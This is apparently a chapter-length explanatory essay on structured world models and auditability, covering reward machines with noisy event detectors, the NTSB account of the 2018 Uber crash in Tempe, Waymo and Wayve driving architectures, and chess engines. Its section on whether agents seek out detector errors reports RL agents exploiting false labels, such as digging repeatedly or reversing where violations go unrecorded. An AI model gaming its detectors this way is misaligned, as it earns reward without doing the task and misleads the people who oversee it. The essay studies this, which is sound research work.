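Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, use the example of a robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. Reaching the depot ends the attempt. The machine needs two stages and two events:

```
Stage 0 (no gold yet):     gold  → stage 1, reward 0
                           depot → end,     reward 0
Stage 1 (gold on board):   depot → end,     reward 1
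Any other step leaves the stage unchanged and pays 0.
```

Formally, a reward machine is a finite-state machine with a start state, one or more end states and a vocabulary of predicates. A labelling function L looks at each step in the environment, from state s through action a to state s′, and returns the set σ of events that occurred. Two further functions give the next machine state u and the reward r:

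```
σ  = L(s, a, s′)
u′ = δ_u(u, σ)
r  = δ_r(u, σ)
```

A reward based only on the robot's position could not express this task, because the reward for arriving at the depot should be 1 or 0 depending on what the robot did earlier. The machine's stage keeps track of this. A designer could instead give the robot small bonuses for digging and for approaching the depot, but would then have to guess what behaviour the mixture encourages, as the designers of the Skiing agent found. A reader can check the machine by going through the stages and asking what each event should do. For example, they might ask whether a robot that reaches the depot without gold should be allowed to go back for some. The second line does not allow this, but it is easy to change.

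This advantage shrinks as tasks grow. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) needed nine states for cleaning a kitchen and six for touching only the pillar of a named colour and then entering a portal. They left out both diagrams, one because of its size and the other because it had too many arrows. They also didn't test whether people can find mistakes in such machines.

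### One false report

The rules of the gold machine are exact, but the labelling function has to classify the ore as gold or not. In the 2024 version of the task, four squares contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold. The robot has only an estimate of the probability that each square contains gold. The estimate is 0.6 for one of the pyrite squares.

The simplest approach is thresholding, which treats an event as having happened if its probability is at least 50%. The robot's record then departs from the truth at the first dig:

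| Step | Reported event | Stage on record | True stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot digs up pyrite | gold | 1 | 0 |
| Robot drives to the depot | none | 1 | 0 |
| Robot reaches the depot | depot | end, reward 1 | end, reward 0 |

No event leads from stage 1 back to stage 0, so the machine can't recover from the error. The log shows a finished delivery, and the only way to discover the failure is to examine the ore. Li and colleagues found that agents using thresholding typically dug at this nearby pyrite square and went straight to the depot.

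### Probabilities over stages, and the trap of repeated readings

Li and colleagues address this by keeping a probability for each machine state, which they call a belief, instead of committing to one state. The agent chooses actions using both its observations and this belief. After one dig at the square above, the belief would be 60% for stage 1 and 40% for stage 0, and a sensible policy would dig somewhere else before risking a trip to the depot.

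The belief has to be updated after every step, and the obvious way to do this goes wrong. Let b be the probability that the robot already has gold and p the probability that the current dig produces some. If every dig is an independent chance, then:

```
b′ = b + (1 − b) · p
```

Suppose the robot keeps digging at a square with p = 0.3. The belief is 30% after the first dig, 51% after the second, 66% after the third and 97% after the tenth. It should stay at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the ore is gold. The belief rises even though the detector rates pyrite as more likely every time, because the machine has no transition back from stage 1.

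Combining the readings with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, doesn't avoid the trap. Say 30% of ores are gold, and a camera reports "gold" for 80% of gold ores and 20% of pyrite ores. A report of gold is then four times as likely if the ore really is gold, so each report multiplies the odds by 4. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If the camera reports gold three times for the same ore, the probabilities are:

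| Reports of gold | Errors independent | Errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 63% |

The middle column is correct if each report has its own random error, such as flicker in the image. If the camera misidentifies a piece of pyrite because its surface is unusually yellow, it will make the same error every time, and the second and third reports add no information. Real detectors usually fall between the two columns, so an auditor who sees 96.5% in a log needs to know how many different views of the ore that figure is based on.

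### What the agents did

Li and colleagues compared thresholding and independent updates with a method that accounts for links between readings. For the gold task, this method simply ignores repeated digs at the same square. In their more complicated tasks, a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, estimates the machine state from the whole history. The agents behaved as follows:

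| Task | Thresholding | Independent updates | Linked readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs up pyrite, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Digs in several squares |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Goes in and does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent must drive through a junction to fetch a package and then return home. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding never records that the agent has run a red light. The penalty for a violation arrives only when the agent gets home. Independent updates worked here because they recorded some probability of a violation, and the agent learned to avoid violations.

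The kitchen task has three chores, each with a one-third chance of being done already, and the agent can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. Updating the beliefs independently at each step counts every step outside as a new one-third chance that a chore is done. After ten steps, the belief that a given chore is done reaches 98%, and the belief that all three are done reaches about 95%, when the correct probability for all three is 1 in 27, or about 4%. Thresholding led to the right behaviour for a poor reason. It assumed that none of the chores was done, so the agent always went in to look.

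Agents that accounted for linked readings did about as well as agents given the true machine state. A recurrent agent without the machine made little progress on any task, so the machine's structure was useful even with unreliable inputs. But the networks learned from 2,000 episodes per task in which every step was labeled with the correct events and machine state. A designer who changes the machine also needs a new network, whereas a detector for "gold" can serve any machine that uses that event. Because such a network can estimate the machine state directly, a log might show a 40% probability of gold on board without showing which dig it came from.

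### Learning the machine from noisy events

Sometimes nobody has written the machine, and the agent must work out the stages from experience. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, built a system for this called PROB-IRM. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task and records a probability for every event at every step.
2. The system draws several definite histories from these probabilities, so that an event with a probability of 0.8 appears in about 80% of them.
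3. A logic-based learning program looks for a machine that is small and explains most of the histories. It pays a cost for each rule and a penalty for each history it leaves unexplained.
4. The agent trains with that machine, using independent belief updates. If the belief at the end of its attempts disagrees too often with the actual outcomes, the system learns a new machine.

The penalties let the system treat an odd history as a sensor error, but it still requires certainty about whether each attempt succeeded, failed or was unfinished. Parać and colleagues suggest in their later paper that a human supervisor could judge this. The robots in the previous two sections had no such judge, so they needed learned reward models.

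Both papers define noise by the share of reported events that are real, which can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Only 2 of the 108 squares in a simulated office have coffee, so only 65% of the sensor's reports of coffee are correct.

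The 2024 experiments used three office tasks, with sensor reports that were correct 100%, 90%, 80% or 50% of the time. PROB-IRM often matched agents with handcrafted machines in a similar number of episodes, but it did worse at 50% accuracy on one task and at both 80% and 50% on the hardest task. In these tests, only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy. When every sensor was noisy, training on the simplest task didn't finish within 24 hours at 50% accuracy, and the lowest practical accuracy was about 75%.

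The 2026 version replaced the table of action values with a neural network and added three tasks in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls. The comparison systems were ISA, which learns machines but takes every sensor report at face value, and a recurrent agent without a machine. Reports were correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and again only the first sensors were noisy:

| Task | PROB-IRM | ISA | Recurrent agent |
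|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at all levels | Much worse with noise | Not solved reliably |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at all levels | Much worse with noise | Failed |
| Places A, B, C, D in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Failed with noise | Failed |
| Red, green, blue | Solved at all levels | Much worse with noise | Learned more slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at all levels | Worse with noise | Learned more slowly |
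| Red, green, blue, cyan | Solved at all levels | Failed even without noise | Failed |

PROB-IRM performed nearly as well as agents with a handcrafted machine on most of these tasks, though it usually took longer because it had to learn the machine first. ISA failed on the last task without noise because its learning program ran out of time. PROB-IRM also struggled with longer tasks. With reports correct 80% of the time, its performance started to drop when the agent had to visit four places in order, and it collapsed at five. At that accuracy, all five reports are correct in only about a third of successful attempts.

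### Whether a learned machine says what the task is

A learned reward machine is short enough to read, but it may not represent the task correctly. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after passing the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits every attempt requires only going to the office and omits the coffee. It works in that building, but an agent using it in another building would skip the coffee.

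The penalties can also remove a valid part of the task. In another example from Parac and colleagues, the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B, and it has done each once. The penalty is 5 for ignoring the visit to B and 6 for adding a rule for B, so the system keeps a machine that accepts only A. After more visits to B, it switches to a machine that accepts only B, and it can keep alternating. They consider endless alternation unlikely in practice. Still, the learning program has difficulty distinguishing a rare but legitimate way of succeeding from a sensor error, and a person who knows the task is better placed to tell them apart.

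A reward machine that describes the task correctly doesn't always perform best. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the machine learned by PROB-IRM outperformed the correct, handcrafted one. With the handcrafted machine, small probabilities of false coffee and office reports accumulated until the system could wrongly treat the task as finished. They accumulated more slowly with the learned machine. Its rules therefore partly corrected for bad sensors, and a reader who took them purely as a description of the task would be misled.

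### Did agents seek out detector errors?

Some agents exploited unreliable event detectors in a limited sense. Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents with independent updates usually "exploited errors" by digging repeatedly in one square. The later traffic agents reversed through the junction, where the method couldn't record a violation.

This differs from robots learning to fool an image classifier, because the 2024 agents received the true reward during training, which was zero for bringing pyrite to the depot. The agents' behaviour probably arose because their input showed stage 1 after both real and false gold, so training gave false gold some of the credit for real deliveries. In the pillar task, however, the agents avoided detector errors. The detectors were least certain at the edge of a pillar's range, and the agents could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer.

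PROB-IRM gives agents a more direct incentive, because it computes the reward from the belief:

```
reward = (rise in probability of success) − (rise in probability of failure)
```

If a false report raises the probability of success from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent receives a reward of 0.3 without making any progress. Neither PROB-IRM paper reports agents seeking out places where false reports occur. Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem of repeated readings and show the agent's belief that it has coffee rising from 65% to 96% while it stands still, but they say this had little practical effect in their experiments.

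That may depend on the sensors. If errors are random at each reading, the agent can't count on getting the same false report when it returns to a place, but a trained classifier can make the same mistake there every time. In the one test that used trained classifiers as sensors, agents with learned reward machines and agents with handcrafted ones both performed worse than usual. Parac and colleagues don't say whether those agents spent time where the classifiers were wrong.

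### What the specification still guarantees

Even when the labels are wrong, the gold machine gives a reward of 1 only after the detector reports gold and then the depot. This guarantee, like any formal proof about the machine alone, doesn't cover whether the reports are true. Li and colleagues also prove that the choice of detector doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, as long as the true labels determine the reward. The specification therefore remains a correct standard for judging the agent, even when the agent can't tell whether it has met it.

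*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) shows by example that, when the labels are wrong, there may be no reward machine that reproduces the true rewards, so a correct one cannot be learned. In the gold task, for example, one robot delivers gold and another delivers pyrite, and the detector outputs "gold, depot" for both. The true rewards are 1 and 0, but a reward machine must give the same rewards for the same sequence of labels. If someone has checked the ore, this conflict shows that the detector fails to distinguish gold from pyrite. If the rewards come from the same detector, both deliveries get a reward of 1 and no conflict appears.

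## The Uber crash in Tempe: objects outside the system's categories

In the gold task, every piece of ore was either gold or pyrite, so the detector's labels covered every case, even though it could apply them wrongly. On a public road, some objects fit none of a detector's labels well. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to work out how the software had classified her during those seconds, and published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

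### How the car represented other road users

The car was a modified Volvo XC90 that could drive itself only on routes Uber had mapped in advance. It had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar unit, which measures distances with laser light. The software used their data to build a list of objects and calculate each one's speed and heading. It also classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

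To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions, called its tracking history, with a goal that depended on its class and location:

| Class and location | Goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in a travel lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for its history |
| Bicycle in a travel lane | Usually to follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for its history |
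| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | None | Possibly across the road, if the class stayed the same and the observed speed suggested it |
| Other | None | Stays where it is |

Whenever an object's class changed, the car's software stopped using the object's tracking history and treated it as a new object. An object classed as "other" counted as an obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. These rules were part of the car's transition function.

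### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. The woman was walking from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand side of the road. The log contains the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
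| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. The left lane was 13.6 feet wide, so she was moving across the road at roughly 4 mph. None of the software's predictions during those 2.4 seconds included this movement. After each change of class, the software had no earlier position to compare with the new one, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted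 that she would travel along the lane.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software first detected that a collision was imminent.

The software predicted her path from the current class alone, much as thresholding in the gold task used only the more likely label. The repeated switching between classes was a sign that she didn't fit the categories. An agent that looks for gaps in its own ontology might have used this sign, but Uber's software started each prediction afresh.

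### What was missing from the model

The software had a class for pedestrians, but it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB gives this as one of three reasons for the wrong predictions. The other two are that the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian and that it lost her history each time it changed her class.

These faults affected different parts of the model. The misclassification was a failure of grounding. The ontology probably made it more likely, because a person walking beside a bicycle shares features with two of its classes. The missing goal was a gap in the ontology, and discarding the history was a mistake in the rules for prediction. The faults also made each other worse. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it could have predicted the crossing from her speed even without a goal.

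Someone reading the model could have found the missing goal without a road test, by checking what the model would predict for a person crossing between junctions. Uber already knew that people did this. Its training for the operators who supervised the cars covered jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians during tests. Uber's cars had also driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even so, either nobody at the company noticed the gap or nobody acted on it.

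After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's history when its class changed. The company then simulated the crash with a newer version of the software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Uber's engineers already knew the case they were simulating, and the result doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new version also recognised her as a pedestrian.

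### Braking, the operator and the company

The software did not brake hard after it recognised the danger. If a situation required braking harder than 0.71 g or a very sudden change in braking, the software treated it as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

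The delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 73 feet from her when the delay began. The software had to increase its braking gradually, so even if it had braked at once within its limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, by a rough calculation. Immediate full braking might just have stopped the car in time. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away, and full braking would have stopped it in about 70 feet.

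Volvo's emergency braking might also have prevented the death. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time.

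The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos from the cameras that faced them. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road tests. The NTSB expected a developmental system to misclassify objects and criticised Uber mainly for having too little protection when this happened. It also listed as contributing factors the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle tests.

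### What investigators could recover from the log

The explicit classes made this failure possible, because the software tied the woman's tracking history to her class and discarded it when the class changed. They also made the failure easy to trace. The log shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and then repeatedly predicted the wrong path. In the video from the car's forward-facing cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so someone with only the video might have concluded that the car had detected her too late.

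The log records the changes of class, but investigators had to learn from the company that each change erased the history and that the model had no goal for jaywalking. The log also doesn't show why the lidar data led to "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. Investigators could check the car's recorded speeds against Volvo's separate recorders, but those recorders contained nothing about the classes.

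Suppose the car had instead used a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into a planned path, with no list of objects. An auditor with saved sensor data and planned paths could still show that the woman was detectable and that the car planned to drive on. But several explanations would fit this record. The network might not have distinguished her from the background, or it might have represented her as standing still. It might also have represented her movement correctly but given it too little weight in choosing a path.

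The auditor could narrow these down by rerunning the network on altered recordings, such as one without the bicycle or one with a crosswalk painted on the road. If the car braked without the bicycle, the bicycle would be part of the explanation. Luo and colleagues found Robometer's fault in a similar way, by changing the instruction and comparing the scores. These tests require a working copy of the network, realistic alterations and a good guess about what to change, whereas the class changes in Tempe were already in the log.

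Developers could also train a decoder to estimate named variables from the network's internal numbers. *Wayve*, an unofficial technical analysis, describes a similar method at the British company Wayve. According to the analysis, Wayve's network plans the car's path without a separate perception module, but its developers also decode depth, the state of traffic lights and the type of object at each point in the image. Such outputs would help an auditor check what information the network contains, but they would not prove that the network used it, since a decoder might find the woman's position in numbers that had no effect on the planned path.

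Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes LINGO, a Wayve system that narrates the car's driving and answers questions about it. An investigator could ask such a system why the car didn't stop. The answer would be easier to read than a table of classes, but an auditor would have to test whether it matched the actual cause of the decision.

### Waymo's case for keeping named objects

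Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, now combines named objects with unlabelled vectors. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose components exchange learned vectors, so that developers can train the whole system together. The model also outputs a compact list of objects, their attributes and elements of the road network.

Waymo says this list helps check the car's planned path while driving, makes large simulations more efficient and physically accurate, and provides feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. The feedback bears directly on goals because a designer with an explicit list of objects can write a penalty for any path that brings the car too close to another road user. On the road, such a penalty would still depend on the detectors.

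Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws while the car is driving, and blocks those that break a rule or risk a collision. Waymo argues that it is hard to understand how a system reached a decision when it turns pixels directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a similar argument from Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, who pointed out that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

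Such checks may be limited by the predictions they rely on. In the Tempe log, every prediction until 1.5 seconds before impact placed the woman outside the car's path, so a checker that relied on those predictions would have approved the plan. A useful checker needs its own estimate of where things are going. Waymo calls its checking layer independent, but according to its earlier account, the component that generates the car's paths also generates signals for checking them. An error in that component could therefore affect both the paths and the checks, depending on what else the checker uses.

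The list of objects may also explain less of the car's behaviour than Uber's list did. The learned vectors can influence the path without passing through any named object, which makes them a side channel like those in some concept bottleneck models. A future log might correctly show a pedestrian crossing the road but not the reason for the car's bad decision, because that reason lay in the vectors.

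Waymo's main evidence is its safety record, which Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* for more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, in three categories: crashes with airbag deployment, with injuries, and with serious injuries or worse. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of cities. They are evidence that a car with structured representations can be safe, but they can't show how much those representations contribute. Measuring that would require comparing versions of the same system with and without them, which neither of Waymo's two posts does.

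### Wayve's case against hand-made structure

Developers of end-to-end systems object that engineers can't list everything a car will meet. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the interviewer recalls that when Alex Kendall started Wayve in 2017, most self-driving software was a huge amount of hand-written code meant to cover every unusual case, such as a double-parked car. Wayve instead trains a network on a large amount of driving data. IoT Insider says the system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions without relying heavily on detailed maps or hand-written rules.

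The Tempe crash supports this objection, because the engineers had left out a common behaviour. A network trained on many examples of people pushing bicycles across roads might have slowed down without a class for them. But if its training data had too few such examples, especially at night, the network would have a similar gap, and nobody could find it by reading a list of goals.

Wayve's main evidence is that its software can drive in unfamiliar places. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan's *UK self-driving firm Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform* reports the company's claim that it has driven "zero-shot", meaning without prior data from the place, in more than 500 cities. Fabris's 2025 slides on an earlier stage of the same world tour report that fewer than half of the cities were completely absent from the training data, and that Wayve had limited data from partners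 for others. Driving in a new city is good evidence that the software doesn't depend on local maps, but weaker evidence of how it handles rare events, which a short visit may not include.

Such events are hard to test. *Building Worlds to Evaluate Wheels* (Kembhavi, 2025), from Wayve, calls evaluation at scale a central challenge because road tests are expensive and become less informative as visible errors get rarer. For example, to be 95% confident that a dangerous error happens less than once in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without one, and start again after any major change to the network.

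The company's answer is to test in simulation, where its GAIA-3 model generates realistic driving scenes, including dangerous variations of recorded ones. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says results in these scenes closely match those on the road. If so, testers could simulate the Tempe crash hundreds of times with different clothing, lighting and walking speeds, and measure how often the car stops. But they would still have to anticipate a person pushing a bicycle, much as Uber's engineers had to anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

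The two approaches have also moved closer together. Waymo now wants to learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on what it calls "brittle human priors", and it has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models. Its researchers have built an end-to-end model, EMMA. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA as taking images and a command such as "turn left" and producing the points the car should drive through. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a car on the road needs a separate check based on named objects and explicit rules.

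Wayve's road record can't yet settle this. Its cars have begun carrying Uber passengers in London, but IoT Insider reports that a trained driver stays in the car to supervise. The results therefore depend on both the software and the driver, as they did in Tempe.

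## Chess engines and code policies: whether readable rules give readable decisions

Uber's software went wrong partly because its model of the road left out something that people do. A model of chess need not leave anything out, since the rules fit on a few pages, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes what counts as checkmate. In the warehouse robot's terms, the grounding, ontology, transition function and objective are all correct, and every serious player knows them. If a readable world model were enough to make decisions readable, strong players could explain any move a chess program makes. Often they can't, so chess is a good test of the claim that structured models make an agent's decisions easier to understand.

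### Perfect answers that give no reasons

For positions with few pieces, the best move is not even a matter of judgement. An endgame tablebase lists the result of every such position if both sides play perfectly, usually with the number of moves it takes to get there. Programmers build one by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. List every position in which one side is in checkmate.
2. Add the positions in which the other side can give checkmate with its next move.
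3. Add the positions in which every legal move leads to a position from step 2.
4. Continue in this way, one move further from checkmate each time, until no new positions turn up. Any position left over is a draw.

Complete tables exist for chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion positions with exactly seven pieces, and the most compact table of them takes 18.4 terabytes.

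Some entries have an obvious reason. In one position with a king and queen against a lone king, the best move is king to c6, and the whole justification is two lines long:

```
White king to c6
    Black king to b8  →  White queen to b7, checkmate
    Black king to d8  →  White queen to d7, checkmate
```

Anyone who knows the rules can check both lines and see why the move works. But the tables also contain forced wins that take more than 500 moves. Suppose one move in such a position wins and twenty others only draw. A player who asks why the winning move is better can look up each later position, but will find only a result and a number. The number falls by one with each move, and for hundreds of moves this may be the only progress a person can see.

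Even what a table counts can affect which move it recommends. In one position, a table that counts the moves to checkmate recommends a check that leads to mate on the following move. A table that counts the moves to the next winning capture or checkmate recommends taking a rook instead, which delays the mate by one move. A player who didn't know what the table counted might look for a strategic reason for the capture, when it only reflects the objective that the programmers chose.

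People can still have excellent reasons to trust a table. A separate program can compare every entry with the entries one move later, checking, for example, that a win in 200 moves always leads to a position that the opponent loses in 199. This is like a replay check that covers every possible transition. An auditor could therefore confirm that all of the table's decisions are correct without being able to explain why any move is good.

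### Where the reason for a move lies

The rules determine which moves are legal, but whether a legal move is good depends on what can follow it. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, and a game often lasts 40 moves per side. The full tree of possible games therefore has roughly 35^80 branches, or 10^123.

An explanation can be much smaller than the full tree and still be too large to read. To show that a move wins, White needs only one good answer to each legal Black reply. If Black replies five times before the win and has 35 legal moves each time, this leaves 35^5 lines, or about 53 million. Someone who checked one line per second would need 20 months. If Black had only two legal moves each time, there would be 32 lines.

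Without a tablebase, a chess program has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the position is. Early programs used formulas based on human knowledge, such as nine points for a queen and three for a bishop, so people could understand the estimate even if they couldn't follow the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero uses a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The network suggests promising moves and estimates the likely result, and Monte Carlo tree search uses both to decide which lines to explore further. The reason for a move may therefore be spread across many lines of play and thousands of unlabelled numbers in the network.

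*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal values, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. But this method can find only concepts that people already have names for, and like Wayve's decoded outputs, it doesn't show which concepts a decision depended on.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

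Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts without human labels. Their study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, starts from the lines of play that AlphaZero prefers and those that it rejects. Let z_t⁺ be the network's internal values at step t of a preferred line, and z_t⁻ its values at step t of a rejected one. The method looks for a vector v, other than zero and with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that:

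```
v · z_t⁺  ≥  v · z_t⁻     for every step t
```

The preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected one on v at every step, so v may represent something AlphaZero chooses moves to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for things it chooses moves to avoid. They call each such vector a concept.

Many of these vectors apply to only one position or represent something that players already know, so the researchers used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to a weaker program. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions, tested it on others, and compared its progress with training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The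 second filter kept a concept only if it could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. It compares the games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept that passes is not necessarily new to a grandmaster.

Four grandmasters then took part in a test, all of them current or former holders of world championship titles. Each had a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After solving these, they studied AlphaZero's best lines for the same puzzles and then solved an equal number of new ones. They never received a name or description for any concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice:

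| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives 7 of 15 for the last result, but the percentages and the average gain both fit 16.) Altogether, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The low starting score doesn't show how well grandmasters understand AlphaZero in general, because Schut and colleagues had selected these concepts for being unfamiliar.

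Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's answers may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, although the researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves.

The reported standard error also looks too small. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement would probably still be more than chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

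In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated to e3 after Black attacked it with a pawn from h6. The bishop reached the same square, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences of Black's king. In AlphaZero's calculated line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it isn't. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the training and two of four afterwards.

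The pawn on h6 is a reason a player can understand and use, but it comes from AlphaZero's calculated line and the researchers' commentary on it. Nobody could read it directly from the vector. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two positions have in common and that their descriptions may not fully capture the concept. The grandmasters therefore got better at finding AlphaZero's moves without anyone stating the rule behind them. That may be enough for a chess player, but an auditor who has to approve a decision would want to know the rule.

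### Answering "why" and "why not" with a causal graph

The bishop move makes sense as an answer to the question "Why not go to e3 at once?" *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that answers such "why not" questions about alternative actions for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its main example is an agent for a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables.

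A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others, with the agent's actions on some of the arrows. Two of its chains look like this:

```
build supply depot → supply depots → own units → enemy units and buildings destroyed
build barracks     → barracks      → own units → enemy units and buildings destroyed
```

The system uses the agent's experience during training to learn equations for how much each action changes each variable. To answer "Why did you do this?", it names the action's immediate effect, the variables that directly produce the reward, and the reward itself. It leaves out any steps in between so that long chains don't overwhelm the reader.

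The system answers "Why not do that instead?" by estimating when the other action would have been the right choice and reporting how those conditions differ from the present ones. In one example, the agent has one supply depot, and someone asks why it isn't building barracks. According to the equations, barracks would be the better choice with three depots, so the system answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

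This graph describes how the game works, but a separately trained policy chooses the agent's actions, so a sensible explanation may not give the policy's actual reason. For the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle, a hand-drawn graph that linked scoring only to the ball would have produced a convincing but false explanation. Madumal and colleagues partly checked for this problem by using the learned equations to predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method could not handle well.

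They then tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, divided into four groups of 30. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. Afterwards, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
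|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

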